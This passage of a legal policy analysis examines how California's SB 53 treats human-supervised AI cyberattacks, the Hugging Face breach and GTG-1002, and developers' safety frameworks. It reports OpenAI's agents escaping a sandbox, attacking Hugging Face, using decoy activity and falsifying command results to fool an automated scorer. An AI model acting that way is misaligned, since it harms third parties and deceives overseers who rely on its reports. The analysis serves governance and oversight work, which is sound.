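Researchers already use tests of unsupervised hacking to judge how much a model could help people carry out cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum standard for cyber misuse, defined as an AI system helping a human cause harm. Under the paper's lowest threshold, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. The model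 works alone in that test, so a developer would learn about both case 3 and case 4 from the result.

Anterola and colleagues also apply SB 53's $1 billion figure to hacking by people. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the average harm, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. On their central estimates, keeping the added harm below $1 billion would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public service gives them. They describe their inputs as illustrative and acknowledge that they compare annual totals with a threshold for a single incident. For example, 2,000 attacks costing $1 million each would add $2 billion to the annual total, but each would be far below the statutory threshold.

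The paper's summary of the statutory definition gives the harm figures but omits the oversight condition. So although the paper offers a way to measure the danger from human-directed hacking, it isn't evidence that SB 53 requires developers to measure it.

### Reporting harm that has happened

After the attack in case 3, the developer has to decide whether it lacked meaningful human oversight. On the narrow reading the attack had oversight, while on the broad reading the answer depends on how carefully the hacker reviewed each stage. A developer could correctly warn that its model poses a catastrophic risk, learn that a hacker had used the model to cause $1.2 billion in damage, and have no duty to report the attack because the hacker was overseeing it.

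The wording of the reporting duty, which covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", doesn't change this result. The developer warned about the risk of an incident in which the model attacks unsupervised. A supervised attack is a different event, so the damage it causes doesn't mean that risk has materialized, even if an unsupervised attack would have caused the same damage.

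The word "foreseeable" could also be a problem if an unsupervised agent caused $1 billion in damage in a way nobody could have predicted. Its developer might argue that no foreseeable risk had materialized. A court would probably resist that argument, because the act's findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge.

Harm from a catastrophic risk is only one of four kinds of critical safety incident, and the table shows for which of them the oversight condition matters. "Weights" are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model privately.

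| Kind of incident | Harm required | Does the oversight condition matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes for cyberattacks and the listed crimes, but not for weapons or a model evading control |
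| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None | Indirectly, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes it |

A cyberattack that destroys money and data but hurts nobody will usually be reportable only as harm from a catastrophic risk, because that is the only category in which property damage counts. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) say that property damage is enough to make the theft of a model's weights reportable. But they cite the Labor Code's definition, which applies to the protections for employees. The definition that governs developers' reports requires death or bodily injury for such thefts.

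Legislators added some of these harm requirements late. A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists an amendment that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The harm requirements do not apply to deception, as Gomez and colleagues also found.

One paper proposes a method for deciding which incidents deserve an international response and compares it with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. It tests the method on ten incidents, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, which qualified for immediate escalation. The method doesn't consider whether a person supervised the AI. It also lets officials group smaller incidents that share a cause, whereas SB 53 has no rule for adding incidents together.

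The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), includes "serious harm to property" that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. It has no condition about human oversight, so an incident-reporting law doesn't need California's condition. The paper also confirms that New York's amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same gap will exist in New York when its law takes effect.

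### Why the Hugging Face breach wasn't reportable

On August 10, 2026, a state official told a legislative hearing that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local identified the official as Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division of the Office of Emergency Services. The account of his testimony doesn't specify which requirement he meant.

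Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give the most detailed legal analysis. They rule out three of the four kinds of incident because those require harm the breach didn't cause, since nobody was hurt and the known losses were far below $1 billion. That leaves deception, which they divide into three requirements.

First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its own developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had described decoy activity meant to obscure the attack, but deceiving the victim isn't enough. Better evidence came in late August, when outside investigators reported that agents had falsified command results to fool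 OpenAI's automated scorer, which arguably deceived the developer.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the statute's wording better. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of specified targets, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. The exclusion appears only in the provision on deception, so a test that killed someone could still be reportable as a loss of control.

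Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest requirement. They argue that an incident with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. They may be understating the evidence, since the agents broke into a working business with nobody directing them, and a catastrophic attack would require much the same ability. But the statute ties the increased risk to the way the model deceives its developer, and faking results for a test scorer is weak evidence of whether a model could cause $1 billion in damage.

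Snow was therefore probably right, although the deception category makes his conclusion less certain than his brief answer suggests. He also testified before the investigators published their findings. OpenAI had connected the breach to its own agents on July 20, so if the breach had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would have been August 4.

Bailey reaches the same conclusion for California, Illinois and New York, although the Illinois and New York laws weren't yet in force. This reasoning doesn't rely on the oversight condition, and deleting the condition wouldn't have made the breach reportable, because the damage would still have been too small. If the agents had caused $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, because nobody was watching them during the attack. The separate item on evading a developer's control might have applied too.

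### A billion-dollar version of GTG-1002

The opposite is true of GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign in which people chose the targets and approved the break-ins while Claude did most of the work. Suppose the spies had instead used Claude to erase one victim's systems, causing $1.2 billion in damage. This example involves destruction rather than spying because a victim still has the data after someone copies it, and a court might not treat copying as "damage to, or loss of, property".

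| Event | Enough harm? | Oversight condition met? | Reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Probably | No |
| The same breach with $1.2 billion in damage | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| GTG-1002 | No | No on the narrow reading, uncertain on the broad reading | No |
| GTG-1002 with $1.2 billion in damage to one victim | Yes | No on the narrow reading, uncertain on the broad reading | No on the narrow reading, uncertain on the broad reading |

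The other kinds of incident wouldn't require a report. Nobody was hurt, and although the spies deceived Claude, Claude didn't deceive its developer, Anthropic. Claude was also working for its users, so it would be hard to say that it had evaded their control. So Anthropic's duty to report would depend on whether the operators' few decisions were meaningful oversight.

Anthropic would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, and its logs might not show what the operators had read. The easiest course would be to report the attack even if Anthropic was unsure it qualified. SB 53 has no penalty for reporting an event that turns out not to qualify, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Anthropic published an account of the real campaign though it apparently had no legal duty to. The condition matters most when a developer would rather not disclose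 an attack, because it gives the developer a plausible reason not to report it.

The victim could also submit a report, since the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. But the reporting form must ask why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a victim might not know which AI model the attackers used. The office also doesn't have to review public reports.

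### What developers' own frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, doesn't repeat the oversight condition. Its "cyber offense" category covers the risk of enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The category doesn't exclude human attackers who supervise the model closely.

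OpenAI deals with crimes by a model separately from cyberattacks, under "loss of control". That category includes "autonomous conduct" that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI therefore requires conduct to be autonomous for these crimes but not for cyberattacks. SB 53 did much the same in July 2025, before legislators extended the requirement to both.

OpenAI ranks models' hacking abilities in three tiers:

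- **Tier 1** includes models that may give material technical help to people running attacks with known methods.
- **Tier 2** covers models that give small organizations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Tier 3** covers models that can attack well-protected targets with little or no human help, the same standard as the "Critical" level in OpenAI's internal safety rules.

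OpenAI ranks a model higher if it can work alone, but its assessment also includes models that need a person. Cases 1 to 4 all fall under the cyber category.

Anthropic announced its framework for SB 53 in December 2025. The announcement lists "cyber offense" separately from sabotage and loss of control, and it doesn't limit the category to attacks without human oversight. *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), by Bloomberg Government, describes the risk simply as cyberattacks. Listing cyber offense separately from loss of control suggests that it includes misuse by people, though the name alone doesn't show the category's exact limits.

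Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 focuses on models that help attackers. In the version that Anterola and colleagues quote, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. "Uplift" means the extra ability a model gives its users, so a model can provide uplift even when a hacker supervises it. Google published this version before SB 53 took effect, and the law binds Google to it only if the company has adopted it as its SB 53 framework.

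European law may explain some of this breadth better than California law does. OpenAI uses the same document to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code lists weapons, cyber offense, large-scale manipulation and loss of control as high-risk areas, and OpenAI's framework has the same four categories. Anthropic also says its framework serves "other regulatory requirements" besides SB 53. A company that wrote a separate framework for California might make it narrower.

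### Whether a broader promise is binding

A large frontier developer must "comply with" its own framework or face SB 53's civil penalties, so a promise that goes beyond the statutory definition can become a legal duty.

OpenAI, for example, promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. Suppose its staff decided that a new model would give criminal gangs an unacceptable amount of help, and executives released it without further safeguards. California could argue that OpenAI had broken its framework, even if every gang was likely to supervise the model closely.

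SB 53 defines a framework as a developer's protocols for dealing with "catastrophic risks", so OpenAI could reasonably argue in its defence that its promises about other risks aren't part of the framework the law enforces. That defence would be fairly strong for political manipulation, which OpenAI's document covers but the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't. It would be weaker for hacking, because OpenAI uses the same tiers, tests and safeguards whether or not a person supervises the attack. OpenAI also presents the document, without excluding any part, as its framework under the California law.

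OpenAI's vague wording may protect it more than the definition does. The company says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable" and decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment", so an outsider would struggle to prove that it had broken those promises. At the August 10 hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

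A broad framework doesn't necessarily lead to more reports to the state, either. OpenAI investigates many kinds of safety incidents internally, then checks whether the law requires an outside report or whether contacting someone is advisable. The company could treat a human-directed attack that caused a billion dollars in damage as a serious incident under its own plan and still conclude that it had no duty to report it to California.

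A developer can also narrow its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, along with a justification, within 30 days. The change doesn't need state approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A developer could apparently change its rules and wait almost a month before telling the public, although the Attorney General might argue that the published version stayed binding until then. OpenAI's process adds some scrutiny by sending material changes to a safety committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company.

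Anthropic has praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly", which is accurate, but developers have already weakened promises in public. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's voluntary safety policy dropped its cyber category in February 2026, after an earlier version had left the exact threshold undecided. That change didn't affect Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

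A developer could copy the oversight condition into its framework, but the law would still require the framework to cover models that could foreseeably carry out a catastrophic cyberattack on their own.
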